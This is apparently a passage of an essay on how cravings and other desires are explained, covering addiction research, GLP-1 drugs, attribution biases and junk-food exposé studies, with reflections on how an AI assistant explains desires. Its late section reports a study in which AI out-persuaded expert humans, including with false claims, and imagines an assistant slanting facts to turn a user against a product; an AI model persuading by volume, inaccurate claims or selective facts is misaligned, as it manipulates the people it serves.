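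The model represents past use as a scale of addictive states. One of Bernheim and Rangel's simulations has 51 states, and each week of use carries a 5% chance of moving up by one, so a user climbs one step after about 20 weeks of use on average. Each step makes the hot mode more likely and lowers the user's general well-being. This fits the common pattern in which someone uses a drug for a long time before it causes serious trouble.

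The model explains some behaviour that is puzzling if people always choose what they prefer. Some people who are trying to stop drinking take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. A person who trusted his future choices would have no reason to penalise them. Addicts also describe some of their drug use as a mistake even while they are doing it. And smokers often fail to quit. Bernheim and Rangel report that in 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% managed more than three months.

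Bernheim and Rangel treat the dopamine response as a forecast of pleasure. Experience corrects this forecast for ordinary goods, but a drug acts directly on the forecasting system, so cues lead it to predict far more pleasure than the drug delivers. If they are right, a craving resembles a false belief, and explaining its origin would debunk it by showing that the forecast behind it is unreliable. Robinson and Berridge instead hold that a craving can persist even if the person doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much. On their view, a craving is more like hunger, which Schechter considers neither rational nor irrational.

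The behaviour of the rats that sought out the shock rod seems to support Robinson and Berridge's view, since repeated pain should have corrected any mistaken forecast of pleasure. But the experimenters stimulated the rats' brains at each visit, and Bernheim and Rangel could reply that this inflated the forecast again. An assistant doesn't have to decide between the two views, because on both of them the strength of a smoker's craving is poor evidence of how much he will enjoy the cigarette or how much he values smoking.

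### Evidence that people with addictions choose

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even a strong addiction can result from rational planning. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on how much he consumes now and on a stock of past consumption, which grows as he uses the drug and shrinks when he abstains. A larger stock makes his life worse but makes each further dose more valuable to him. He foresees both effects and becomes addicted if the lifetime benefits seem to outweigh the costs.

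The view that addicts are rational makes a testable prediction. If smokers look ahead, announcing a future tax should make them smoke less today, because a smaller habit will be cheaper to keep up later. Bernheim and Rangel accept that there is evidence of this. They also mention drug users who enter detoxification to make their next high more intense, with no intention of staying sober. These findings refute the idea that addicts can't plan, but they don't show that every use is rational, because a person in Bernheim and Rangel's cold mode also plans ahead and notices prices.

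The psychologist Gene Heyman made the best-known case for addiction as choice in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009). He argues that an addict repeatedly picks what looks best at the moment, although these choices together leave him worse off. He stresses that most people who become addicted eventually stop, usually without treatment and often for everyday reasons such as a job, a child or the cost. The philosopher Hanna Pickard focuses more on what drugs do for people. Someone who is lonely, in pain or without hope may have strong reasons to keep using a drug that harms him, and she thinks that no single explanation fits everyone.

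Large American household surveys support Heyman on how often people stop. Most respondents who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug no longer were by the time of the interview. These surveys miss people who are homeless, in prison or dead, so they make recovery look more common than it is. Clinics make it look less common because they treat the people who could not stop by themselves.

Robinson and Berridge accept the general pattern. They report that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop by their thirties or forties. They suggest that many of these people may never have become strongly sensitised. That could well be true, but the explanation would be circular if failing to stop were the only sign of sensitisation. The theory needs an independent measure that predicts who will relapse, and there is some evidence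 of one. For example, heroin users whose attention was more strongly drawn to reminders of heroin were reportedly more likely to relapse within three months.

The American sociologist Lee Robins documented recovery among soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam. Bernheim and Rangel note that after the war these soldiers relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the time. This refutes the belief that heroin addiction is permanent, but it doesn't show whether addiction is a choice. People often cite it as proof of choice, since the veterans stopped when they had families and jobs to go home to. However, they had also left behind the barracks, friends and dealers that might have triggered their cravings, and either explanation predicts the low relapse rate.

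A treatment called *contingency management* provides more direct evidence. A clinic gives patients vouchers or small prizes each time they test negative for the drug. Trials have repeatedly found that this helps people abstain, especially from stimulants such as cocaine, although the benefit tends to shrink after the rewards end. If patients will abstain from cocaine for a modest voucher, the desire for cocaine is not irresistible. A critic of the choice view could reply that a patient shouldn't need a voucher if concern for his marriage and health wasn't enough to make him stop. One difference is that the voucher is a more immediate and certain reward than a better marriage or better health.

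Even in rats, the pull of a drug depends on what else is available. Bernheim and Rangel infer that rats, unlike people, have no higher reasoning to restrain the impulse to take a drug. They base this on experiments in which rats with free access to cocaine ignored food and sex and kept taking the drug until they died. But the rats in such experiments had little else to do. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues studied rats that had learned to take methamphetamine or heroin, and found that the rats overwhelmingly chose a short time with another rat over the drug.

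The argument over whether addiction is a brain disease remained open in 2025 and 2026, but the two sides have moved closer than their slogans suggest. Robinson and Berridge concede that addicted people can resist at times, respond to incentives and often choose when to use. They still call addiction compulsive, in the same sense as a starving person's desire for food. A starving person may turn down several meals, but few people could refuse every meal indefinitely. On this view, a craving "distorts the mechanisms of choice" rather than overpowering choice from outside. Heyman could accept much of this, since he also thinks the choices go wrong. The two sides still disagree about how often unusually strong urges, rather than ordinary reasons, explain why someone keeps using a drug, and about whether "disease" is a good word for the result.

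People respond to incentives even when their desires mislead them. A dieter who craves crisps probably won't buy them at ten times the price, but that doesn't show that he approves of the craving. There is still evidence that addicted people can make choices, so an assistant should not tell a smoker that nicotine has taken away his ability to decide, or that his wish to go on smoking can only be a symptom of addiction.

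### Drugs that weaken appetite and craving

A new group of medicines helps test whether a craving is discredited merely because scientists can trace it to a brain mechanism and weaken it with a drug. Semaglutide and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Some patients unexpectedly reported losing interest in alcohol.

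Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 adults either semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide had weaker cravings and drank less on drinking days, but they did not drink on fewer days, and their average consumption across all days was not significantly lower. They also lost about 5% of their body weight. Among the 13 participants who smoked, cigarette use fell more on semaglutide than on placebo, but this group is far too small to show that the drug helps smokers.

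Other trials have had mixed results. The first tested exenatide, an older drug of the same type, on 127 people seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder, only 58 of whom finished, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* (2026). *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* (2026) reports that exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking days overall. It did weaken the brain's response to pictures of alcohol in regions involved in drug reward, and patients with obesity drank less, though the obesity result came from an exploratory analysis and may be due to chance. A third drug, dulaglutide, reduced drinking compared with placebo, according to *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* (2026). Larger trials are under way, and *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) lists one of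 oral semaglutide with 135 participants as complete.

The September 2026 editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* leaves open whether the drugs do this by acting on the brain's reward system, causing weight loss, making alcohol unpleasant, or some combination of these.

Suppose later research shows that they act on the reward system, weakening the desires for wine and dinner by the same route. If that discredited the desire for wine, it would equally discredit the desire for dinner. But hunger is usually a good guide to whether a person should eat, and someone who lost it completely would be in danger. The dopamine findings support the same conclusion. The rats without dopamine, which never ate of their own accord, lacked something every animal needs to pursue anything at all, rather than a bias towards food. The graduate's longing for the monastery presumably depends on dopamine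 too.

The argument also applies when a desire disappears. Suppose a woman on semaglutide stops wanting her evening glass of wine. We understand the cause of her new indifference better than the cause of her old desire, since the indifference began with the injections. If a known brain mechanism discredited a state of mind, she ought to distrust her indifference more than her desire. Nobody would advise that, because she is healthier and perhaps glad of the change.

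Hendershot and colleagues recruited only people who were not seeking treatment or trying to drink less, and the drug weakened their cravings. This shows that a craving has a physical basis, but not that anything was wrong with it. To find that out, one would have to ask how much the drinkers enjoyed drinking, how it affected them, and whether they would miss it.

### What sets some cravings apart

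Cravings for drugs can differ from the desires of the graduate, the mother and the student in three ways. Strong evidence, including experiments, shows what causes the cravings. "Wanting" the drug has separated from liking it, so the strength of the desire no longer matches what the person gets out of it. The person also often disowns the desire, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

Each of these is weak by itself. The retired engineer's painting has a well-evidenced cause. Many people "want" to check who has sent them a message more than they enjoy reading it, and this does them no harm. Watson's man, who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work, disowns something normal. When all three occur, they support one another. If the smoker says he hates needing cigarettes and barely enjoys them, the research explains how that could be true, and his report makes it more likely that the research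 applies to him.

This justifies a fairly narrow difference in how an assistant treats the two cases. It can tell the smoker that his craving will probably be strongest where he used to smoke, and that a strong craving doesn't mean the cigarette will be worth it, but it has no comparable finding to offer the graduate. These findings concern the smoker's craving, and he has other desires. If he wants nicotine pouches because he hopes to stop inhaling smoke, addiction research gives him no reason to distrust that hope, even if it gives him reason to doubt that pouches will end his dependence.

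Nicotine has all three features, though not in every user. Experiments on animals and people show that it acts on the dopamine system, and Bernheim and Rangel cite studies in which blocking dopamine did not change how much pleasure people reported from nicotine. Disavowal is common among American smokers, 70% of whom wanted to quit in 2000. Someone who uses nicotine pouches may be less unhappy with his habit, since he isn't breathing smoke.

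Gambling comes close, but the causal evidence is less direct for most gamblers. The Parkinson's cases show that a dopamine agonist can cause gambling, but most gamblers have never taken one. Uncertainty may play a part. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which rats were more attracted to a cue that predicted food half the time than to one that predicted it every time. Brain scans of compulsive gamblers also show heightened responses to reminders of gambling, but a scan can't easily show whether the response caused the gambling or resulted from it. People who seek help for gambling often disavow their desire to gamble. Most people who gamble never develop a disorder, though, and "addiction" is the wrong word for a habit like buying a lottery ticket on Fridays. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives a lifetime rate of gambling disorder of roughly 0.9% to 2.5% in the general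 public.

With social media, the word goes further beyond the evidence. Many people say they spend more time on it than they would like, but there is much less evidence about the cause. Robinson and Berridge's review of brain scans of behavioural addictions gives food, gambling and sex as examples. Some Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists do develop compulsive internet use, but that shows the effect of the medicine, not the effect of an app on a healthy teenager. Scrolling past the point of enjoyment looks like "wanting" without liking, but it could also be boredom or a way of putting off homework.

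The American court cases of 2026 over harm from social media don't establish that these platforms sensitise the dopamine system. A civil court decides whether a company is legally responsible for harm to the plaintiffs, which can depend on what the company knew and how it designed its product. A verdict against a company is a reason to take those harms seriously, but an assistant shouldn't cite it as a finding of sensitisation when a student asks why she keeps opening an app.

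Of the four, an ordinary desire for sugar is the weakest example of wanting something without a matching degree of pleasure. Researchers chose sweet tastes to study liking because rats and people so reliably enjoy them. In one experiment, rats came to pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, but only because the experimenters had paired sugar with stimulation of the amygdala. When they paired the stimulation with cocaine instead, the rats pursued cocaine and ignored sugar. Some obese people who binge eat show heightened brain responses to reminders of food, and for them the comparison with drugs may be apt. But if a woman who enjoys chocolate and doesn't binge asks an assistant why she wants it every evening, she most likely wants it because she likes it.

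## Experiments on giving and hearing explanations of desires

People often ask why a smoker wants a cigarette but rarely ask why a woman who enjoys chocolate wants chocolate. Addiction research gives one good reason for the difference. Psychologists have found other reasons that have little to do with evidence: people explain someone's conduct differently when they approve of it or think it normal. Other experiments measure what people think and do after hearing where a desire comes from.

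### Approval and the "true self"

Many people believe that everyone has a *true self*, a core that may differ from how the person usually behaves. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to feel that Scrooge discovers his true self when he becomes generous, but few would say the same of a generous man who became a miser. In three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), participants were more likely to say that someone's behaviour reflected his true self if they considered the behaviour morally good.

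The participants' own values affected their answers. In one case, they read about a Christian man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to see the attraction as part of his true self, and conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way. Both groups had read the same facts, none of which showed whether the attraction or the belief was deeper.

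Lee and Feldman repeated two of the studies for a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data. According to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, participants again saw changes for the better as truer to a person than changes for the worse, but the effect was weaker. In one version of the question, the direction of the change accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in answers in the original study and 20% in the replication.

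These results are a problem for discrediting a desire on the grounds that it isn't authentically the person's own, as Schechter's account allows. Suppose an assistant tells the smoker that his craving is "just the nicotine" and tells the graduate that his calling sounds like the real him. The assistant may have evidence for both remarks, or it may only approve of monastic life and disapprove of smoking. An assistant that disapproved of monastic life could as easily say that the graduate's calling came from his upbringing and that his old wish to be a teacher was the real him.

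This problem arises when the approval is the assistant's, so the position that a person's own standards should decide is less exposed to it. If the smoker finds his true self in the desires he approves of, his judgement is close to endorsement, which is already that position's criterion.

### Which behaviour people put down to genes

The review *Causal reasoning about human behavior genetics* (2018) noted that researchers had overlooked the question of whether people's moral assessment of a behaviour affects their willingness to say that genes caused it. Matthew Lebowitz, Kathryn Tabb and Paul Appelbaum answered that question in *Asymmetrical genetic attributions for prosocial versus antisocial behaviour* (2019).

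Across six studies, participants read about someone who behaved well or badly, and rated how much genes had contributed to the behaviour. The good behaviour ranged from warning people about an uneven pavement to protecting the victim of a violent crime, and the bad behaviour from deliberately giving bad advice to committing an assault out of ethnic prejudice. Participants consistently thought that genes had played a smaller part in the bad behaviour than in the good behaviour, both when the researchers had explicitly offered a genetic explanation and when they had rejected one.

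Lebowitz and colleagues suspect that people resist genetic explanations of wrongdoing because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible, and a genetic cause can sound like an excuse. People accept a genetic cause when there is nothing to blame anyone for.

PsyPost's *Why people think kindness is in your DNA but selfishness isn't* describes a later study in which participants read about a person called Pat, who was either generous and kind or selfish and mean. They again attributed the good traits to genes more than the bad ones, whether Pat was a man or a woman, Black or White, so prejudice against particular kinds of people seems unlikely to be the cause.

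The pattern extends to health. In *Is Health More Genetic Than Illness?* (2019), the same three researchers had 610 people read about a woman, Jane, who had depression, a normal mood, obesity or a normal weight. Participants thought genes mattered less for Jane's depression than for her normal mood, and less for her obesity than for her normal weight.

Evidence seems unlikely to justify those answers about weight. Obesity and normal weight are on the same scale, and genes that help explain why some people are heavy also help explain why others aren't. A participant who followed the evidence would have given both similar ratings.

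An assistant could make the same mistake about the student who wants to be extremely rich. It may describe her as naturally driven if it admires ambition, or as choosing money over other things if it disapproves. Both drive and choice could be part of the explanation, and she has said nothing to show which matters more. But nobody in these experiments explained a desire to the person who had it, so the size of any such effect in a real conversation is unknown.

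Approval may not be the only cause. People probably see kindness, good moods and ordinary weight as normal as well as desirable, and they may be quick to attribute anything normal to human nature. To separate the two causes, an experiment has to change which group counts as normal without changing people's moral opinions.

### The group that seems to need explaining

In *The differences that norms make*, Hegarty and Pratto (2004) use norm theory to explain how psychologists and others interpret differences between groups. In this account, people treat one group as the standard without noticing. When they learn that two groups differ, they explain the difference by describing what is special about the other group.

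In the first experiment of this kind, some American students pictured a typical voter, and almost all of them imagined a man. Other students explained why men and women vote differently, and they mostly explained the women's votes. Explaining the men's votes would have been just as relevant, because the difference is equally a fact about both.

Hegarty and Pratto published three experiments on sexual orientation in 2001. They asked 288 participants to explain differences between gay and straight men. Their explanations mostly focused on gay men. Participants also judged gay men's attributes to be easier to change than straight men's, but those who made this judgement were no more likely than others to focus on gay men, so it probably didn't cause that focus.

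The researchers then varied which group seemed normal. Participants explained both groups equally when the sample contained more gay men than straight men, or when they compared people with AIDS, a group in which they saw gay men as typical. Their moral opinions of gay men presumably hadn't changed, but gay men no longer seemed to them to need a special explanation.

Rochlin made this point as a joke in the questionnaire, and the experiments show that people do think this way. They also show that the habit is easy to interrupt, since participants explained the straight men when the experimenters told them to. This is encouraging for the reversal test, which relies on an assistant being able to look for the explanation it hadn't thought of.

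The four people who asked the assistant for help differ widely in how normal their desires seem. Few graduates enter monasteries, and the mother of two may live where hardly anyone has a third child, but many students want to be rich. An assistant that had learned its users' sense of what is normal would probably explain the graduate's and the mother's desires but not the student's.

### What researchers choose to study

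The bias discussed so far is in the person giving the explanation. An assistant could try to correct it by consulting the published evidence, but that evidence may be uneven too, because researchers choose which desires to explain. If they mostly study the causes of desires that they or their funders disapprove of, the assistant will find less evidence about the causes of other desires.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) write in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* that since at least 1950, when a well-known study of the "authoritarian personality" appeared, psychologists have looked for traits that bias the thinking of conservatives. No comparable tradition has argued that liberals are more biased. One view they discuss is that this is partly because most academic psychologists are liberals, who may not see the bias on their own side.

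Researchers often have better reasons than prejudice for studying some desires more than others. Smoking kills people, so governments pay to find out why people smoke, but nobody needs to fund research into why people like novels. Anthropologists study celibacy because it is an evolutionary puzzle, whereas the wish to marry and have children isn't much of one. These priorities are sensible, but they have the same effect on the published evidence as prejudice would.

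An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose society disapproves of 100 desires and approves of 100 others, and 30 in each group have an origin that should make people trust them less. Researchers study 80 of the disapproved desires and 10 of the approved ones. If they are competent and choose at random within each group, they will discredit about 24 disapproved desires and 3 approved ones. An assistant that counted published findings would conclude that disapproved desires are eight times as likely to be suspect, although the proportion is 30% in both groups.

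The assistant could avoid this error by asking what share of the desires researchers studied turned out to have a suspect origin. In the example, that share is 30% for both groups. In real life it is hard to work out, because researchers tend to study the desires they already suspect, and journals are less likely to publish a study that finds nothing wrong.

None of this casts doubt on a particular finding, such as that nicotine causes dependence. The uneven research matters when an assistant compares desires, or treats the lack of research on one of them as a point in its favour. Researchers have scrutinised the student's ambition far less than nicotine. Psychologists could, for instance, test whether people who pursue great wealth come to want money more while enjoying it no more than before, which is the pattern that makes drug cravings suspect. Until someone does, an assistant that says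 little about her ambition should tell her that the research is missing, so that she doesn't take its silence for approval.

An assistant that follows the evidence can therefore apply the same standard to every desire and still produce a slanted result. It can reduce the slant by saying, when the subject comes up, that researchers have studied some desires far more than others, but it cannot remove the slant because it cannot supply the missing studies.

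### Whether symmetry is a finding or an assumption

If the existing research is uneven, the obvious remedy is to test both sides in the same way. Ditto and colleagues tried this for political bias, and the debate that followed showed that the conclusions depend heavily on what counts as "the same way".

Among 951 American visitors to a website, Democrats thought the word "biased" described the average Republican much better than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse. To find out who was right, the researchers combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment presented otherwise identical information in two versions, one that suited participants' politics and one that didn't.

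A 1979 experiment used invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. The studies came in two versions that differed only in their results. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both rated a study as better research when they liked its result. In a 2003 experiment, Democrats and Republicans read about a welfare policy, and both liked it more when they believed their own party supported it.

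The combined results showed a clear bias that was almost the same size in liberals and conservatives. Ditto and colleagues expressed the bias as a correlation, where 0 means that people's politics made no difference to how they evaluated the information. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost disagreed in *False Equivalence*. They pointed out that the original researchers had chosen their topics and materials for purposes other than comparing liberals with conservatives. Most wanted to show that bias exists, so they looked for topics that would provoke both sides. A collection of such studies will tend to make the sides look equal, even if one is more biased about politics in general.

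Baron and Jost also argued that the experiments may not measure bias. If someone has good reason to believe that the death penalty deters murder, it can be rational to doubt a study that finds otherwise, just as a chemist would doubt a student who reported that water boils at 50°C. And they thought social psychologists lean towards treating liberals and conservatives as equivalent, rather than towards favouring liberals.

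In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto, Clark and colleagues (2019) answered each criticism. They wrote that the experiments covered many issues central to American politics and compared the two sides fairly by giving both a similar motive and opportunity to be biased. They had also chosen the kinds of study that are hardest to explain as rational caution. For example, they left out experiments that recorded only whether people's general opinion of the death penalty had changed, and kept those that asked people to judge the quality of the information.

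The researchers made the conditions symmetrical by choosing materials that challenged liberals and conservatives equally. The similarity in their reactions was a finding, since conservatives could still have reacted more strongly than liberals to the same challenge, as one of the two hypotheses under test predicted. The experiments support the conclusion that liberals and conservatives react with similar bias when something challenges them to a similar degree. They don't show how often each side meets such challenges outside the laboratory, which is part of what people mean when they ask who is more biased.

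Most of the original researchers weren't comparing liberals with conservatives. Of the 48 articles that met Ditto and colleagues' criteria, only 11 reported enough to calculate separate results for the two sides, and the team had to request further data or analyses for the rest. That supports Baron and Jost's complaint that the studies were designed for something else, but researchers who weren't thinking about the comparison were also less likely to bias it.

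Anyone who uses the reversal test to check an assistant will face the same dispute, because choosing which desires to pair requires judging which ones are alike.

### Telling teenagers how companies make them want junk food

The best evidence about how people respond to an explanation of where their desires come from is from American schools. *Harnessing adolescent values to motivate healthier eating* (Bryan, Yeager and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised experiment with 536 eighth-graders, most of them 13 or 14 years old, at a Texas middle school. One group read an exposé of the food industry, which said that companies engineer processed food to be as addictive as possible, use misleading labels to make it look healthy, and aim advertisements for the unhealthiest products at poor people and very young children (Chicago Booth, *Broccoli v. French fries*, 2016). Another group read ordinary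 material about nutrition.

The next day, the students chose a drink and two snacks. Scientific American reports that the principal had announced the snacks weeks earlier as a reward for finishing the state's exams, so the students had no reason to connect them with the experiment. The exposé raised the share of students who chose water over sugary drinks by 7 percentage points, and the share who gave up at least one unhealthy snack for something like fruit or carrots by 11 points. Life & Letters' *We're Not Going to Eat It* (2016), an article by two of the researchers, reports that the exposé reduced calories from junk food by 9%. The students who read the ordinary health lesson ate no better than a group that read nothing about nutrition.

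In a second, longer experiment, a new group of eighth-graders read the exposé and then drew or wrote on food advertisements on tablet computers to make the ads honest. According to Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing*, boys in this group bought 31% less unhealthy food and drink in the school cafeteria over the next three months than boys who had the ordinary lesson. Girls' purchases did not differ between the groups. Both boys and girls had a more negative gut reaction to junk food marketing after the exposé, so for girls the explanation seems to have changed a feeling without changing what they bought. The researchers suggest that the ordinary lesson may have worked for girls too, because it mentioned calories, in which case both groups of girls would have improved equally.

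In the preprint *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025), a Spanish team gave 592 adolescents either a 50-minute lesson based on the exposé or an equally long lesson on nutrition. Those who heard about the industry reported eating more fruit and vegetables a week later, but not less junk food. When asked why they ate it, the teenagers mentioned its taste, their friends and its addictiveness. The American lesson was twice as long, and the American researchers had cafeteria records, whereas the Spanish team relied on the teenagers' own reports. The Spanish result is still a reason not to expect the 31% everywhere.

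These lessons combined a causal claim with a verdict and advice. They said that companies had made teenagers want junk food, that this was unjust, and that refusing it was a way to defy the executives responsible. The comparison lesson contained no exposé, so the experiments can't show what the causal claim would have done by itself. Bryan and colleagues think the appeal to values accounted for much of the effect, because teenagers care about making their own decisions and about fairness to vulnerable people.

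If so, the results fit the view that whether a desire's origin counts against it depends on the standards of the person who has the desire. A teenager who didn't mind being influenced would have little reason to act on the same facts.

A school lesson also has a different purpose from a reply to a question. The researchers wanted pupils to eat less junk food, so they chose the facts most likely to achieve that. An assistant that told the man who asked about nicotine pouches only the most infuriating facts about their makers would be trying to turn him against the pouches, even if every fact were true.

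### The "truth" campaign

The approach resembles that of "truth", an earlier national advertising campaign against smoking. The American Legacy Foundation launched it in 2000 with money from a legal settlement with tobacco companies. The advertisements told teenagers how the industry had marketed cigarettes and hidden their dangers, mostly without telling them not to smoke.

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the "truth" anti-smoking campaign in 2005 by comparing places where teenagers had seen more of its advertisements with places where they had seen fewer. Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22% of that fall, or roughly 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. This is a small change in any one teenager's chances of smoking, but it represents a large number of teenagers across the country. The advertisements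 were not assigned at random, however, so places with more exposure may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for.

A comparison with another campaign suggests that the content of the advertisements mattered. The tobacco company Philip Morris was running advertisements with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke", which gave advice without explaining where the desire to smoke came from. In an earlier study, Farrelly and colleagues found that teenagers who had seen "truth" advertisements were more hostile to tobacco, while those who had seen the company's advertisements were, if anything, more open to smoking. But "truth", like the school lesson, gave teenagers someone to be angry with as well as an explanation.

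Most of the teenagers in these studies were deciding whether to start smoking, whereas the man who wants pouches has smoked for years. Learning that a company manipulated him at sixteen may make him angry, but it won't remove his dependence, and his desire now has a partly biological explanation.

### Blame, stigma and confidence in recovery

It is uncertain whether biological explanations reduce the blame placed on offenders, as might be expected. Lynch, Lane and colleagues (2019), in *How information about perpetrators' nature and nurture influences assessments of their character*, describe earlier findings as mixed, and note that most of the research concerned extreme physical harm and had not clearly separated genes from environment. Lebowitz and colleagues' results suggest one reason for the mixed findings. If people resist genetic explanations of bad behaviour, some participants may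 never have accepted the explanation being tested.

The evidence on mental illness is clearer. In 2013 Erlend Kvaale, Nick Haslam and William Gottdiener combined 28 experiments in which some participants heard a biological or genetic explanation of a psychological problem. Those participants blamed people with the problem less, by about a third of a standard deviation, but were more pessimistic about recovery, by about a quarter. The explanations did not usually change how willing participants were to live or work near someone with the problem. They seemed to make participants see such people as more dangerous, but that result may be due to journals being more likely to publish striking findings.

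Many biological conditions improve, and learning changes the brain too. But someone who thinks of biology as fixed, and believes that a faulty gene or a damaged brain causes depression, may understandably conclude that talking, exercise or effort can't help. In other experiments, Lebowitz and colleagues reduced the pessimism of people with depression by teaching them that the biology involved can change.

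In most of this research, people judge strangers. *Causal reasoning about human behavior genetics* warns that people may reason differently about themselves, and an assistant will usually be talking to the person whose desire it is explaining. In a small 2014 experiment closer to that situation, Joshua Kemp, James Lickel and Brett Deacon gave people who had experienced depression a fake biological test. They told some that it showed a chemical imbalance in the brain and others that it showed none. Those who heard about the imbalance did not blame themselves any less than the others, but they were more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could manage their own low moods.

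The participants knew their own depression from having lived through it, but they still believed an invented, scientific-sounding explanation of it enough to lose some confidence. This is experimental support for Schechter's claim that a false explanation can have the same effect as a true one, although here the explanation undermined people's hopes rather than a desire.

The wording of an explanation of addiction may matter as much as the facts. Jeni Burnette and colleagues reported in 2019 that people with signs of a substance use problem felt more able to handle it after reading that people can change their relationship with drugs than after reading that addiction is a disease. The study measured confidence and intentions, which may not prevent relapse.

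An explanation meant to weaken the smoker's craving may also weaken his hope of stopping. If an assistant tells him that nicotine's effects on his brain can last for years, he may decide that there is no point in trying. The assistant can reduce that risk without omitting anything by adding that cravings pass and that many people as dependent as he is have stopped. These facts are as well supported as the facts about dopamine, so leaving them out would distort the explanation.

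### When the explanation comes from an assistant

The participants in these experiments read an article, saw an advertisement or heard a test result. An assistant can also answer questions, respond to objections and adapt to what someone has just said, which may make its explanations more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that measured how persuasive AI can be when it tries.

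In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Ordinary people moved the ratings by 4.7 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. Professional fundraisers moved them by 6.9 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3 after about eight hours of paid research, and AI by about 13. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

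The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12, and the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds.

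Inaccurate claims were about as strongly related to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

This matters for explanations of desires because plausible causes are easy to produce. An assistant could give the student a page of possible causes of her ambition within seconds. Each would be a guess, but together they might sound like a diagnosis. If the assistant instead gave her one sentence on the best-supported cause and noted how good the evidence is, she would be less likely to accept the explanation uncritically and would have more to check.

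An ordinary assistant may have a smaller effect. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, whereas an assistant that only explains is not supposed to argue for anything. The participants were also discussing national policy, which many of them knew little about, and AI's lead over people was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue. The student's knowledge of her own ambition might therefore make her harder to sway, but some people believed the fake depression test despite knowing a great deal about their own moods.

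The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

But a person can act long before an effect fades. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than those who had chatted about something else, and those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving, but the charity kept the earlier donations. A woman who is thinking about a third child has months to recover from a glib explanation, provided she doesn't keep asking for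 more, but a graduate who withdraws his application to the monastery the same evening he hears one may not get the place back.

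## Broadcast regulation and the question of who decides what is settled

A person can act on a glib explanation within hours, so it matters who decides which explanations an assistant treats as sound. All three positions require someone to make that decision. Anyone who treats desires alike must decide which desires are comparable, and anyone who follows the evidence must decide when it is strong enough. Even an assistant that defers to the person's own standards must judge whether a smoker who says he has no wish to quit is expressing his values or his craving. Governments faced a similar problem when they required broadcasters to be fair about controversial questions, because an official then had to decide which questions were controversial.

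### The fairness doctrine and equal time

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, adopted the *fairness doctrine* in 1949. Ruane (2011) explains in *Fairness Doctrine*, a report for Congress, that the policy required stations to cover issues of public importance and to do so fairly. The issues did not have to concern elections, and in some communities they included workers' rights or the building of a nuclear plant.

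People often confuse the doctrine with the *equal time* rule, a law requiring a station that gives airtime to one candidate for office to offer the others the same opportunity. Reason's *Brendan Carr's 'Equal Time' Threat Against The View Is Blatantly Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that if the rule applied to all programmes, a station that interviewed one leading candidate for governor of California would have to accommodate 60 more. Congress exempted genuine news programmes in 1959 to avoid this kind of problem.

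An official can largely check equal time by looking at who is on the ballot and how much airtime each candidate received. The fairness doctrine was looser. It gave no particular person a right to appear, and it let the station choose the speaker, format and time of broadcast, provided its judgement was reasonable and in good faith.

A listener who thought a station was unfair first complained to the station and then to the FCC. The listener had to show that the station had neglected the other side in its overall programming, since a single one-sided programme broke no rule. The FCC dismissed most complaints. When it upheld one, it could tell the station to broadcast the other side and could consider the station's record when its licence came up for renewal. It hardly ever enforced the duty to cover important issues at all. The usual example of enforcement is from 1976, when it faulted a West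 Virginia station for ignoring strip mining.

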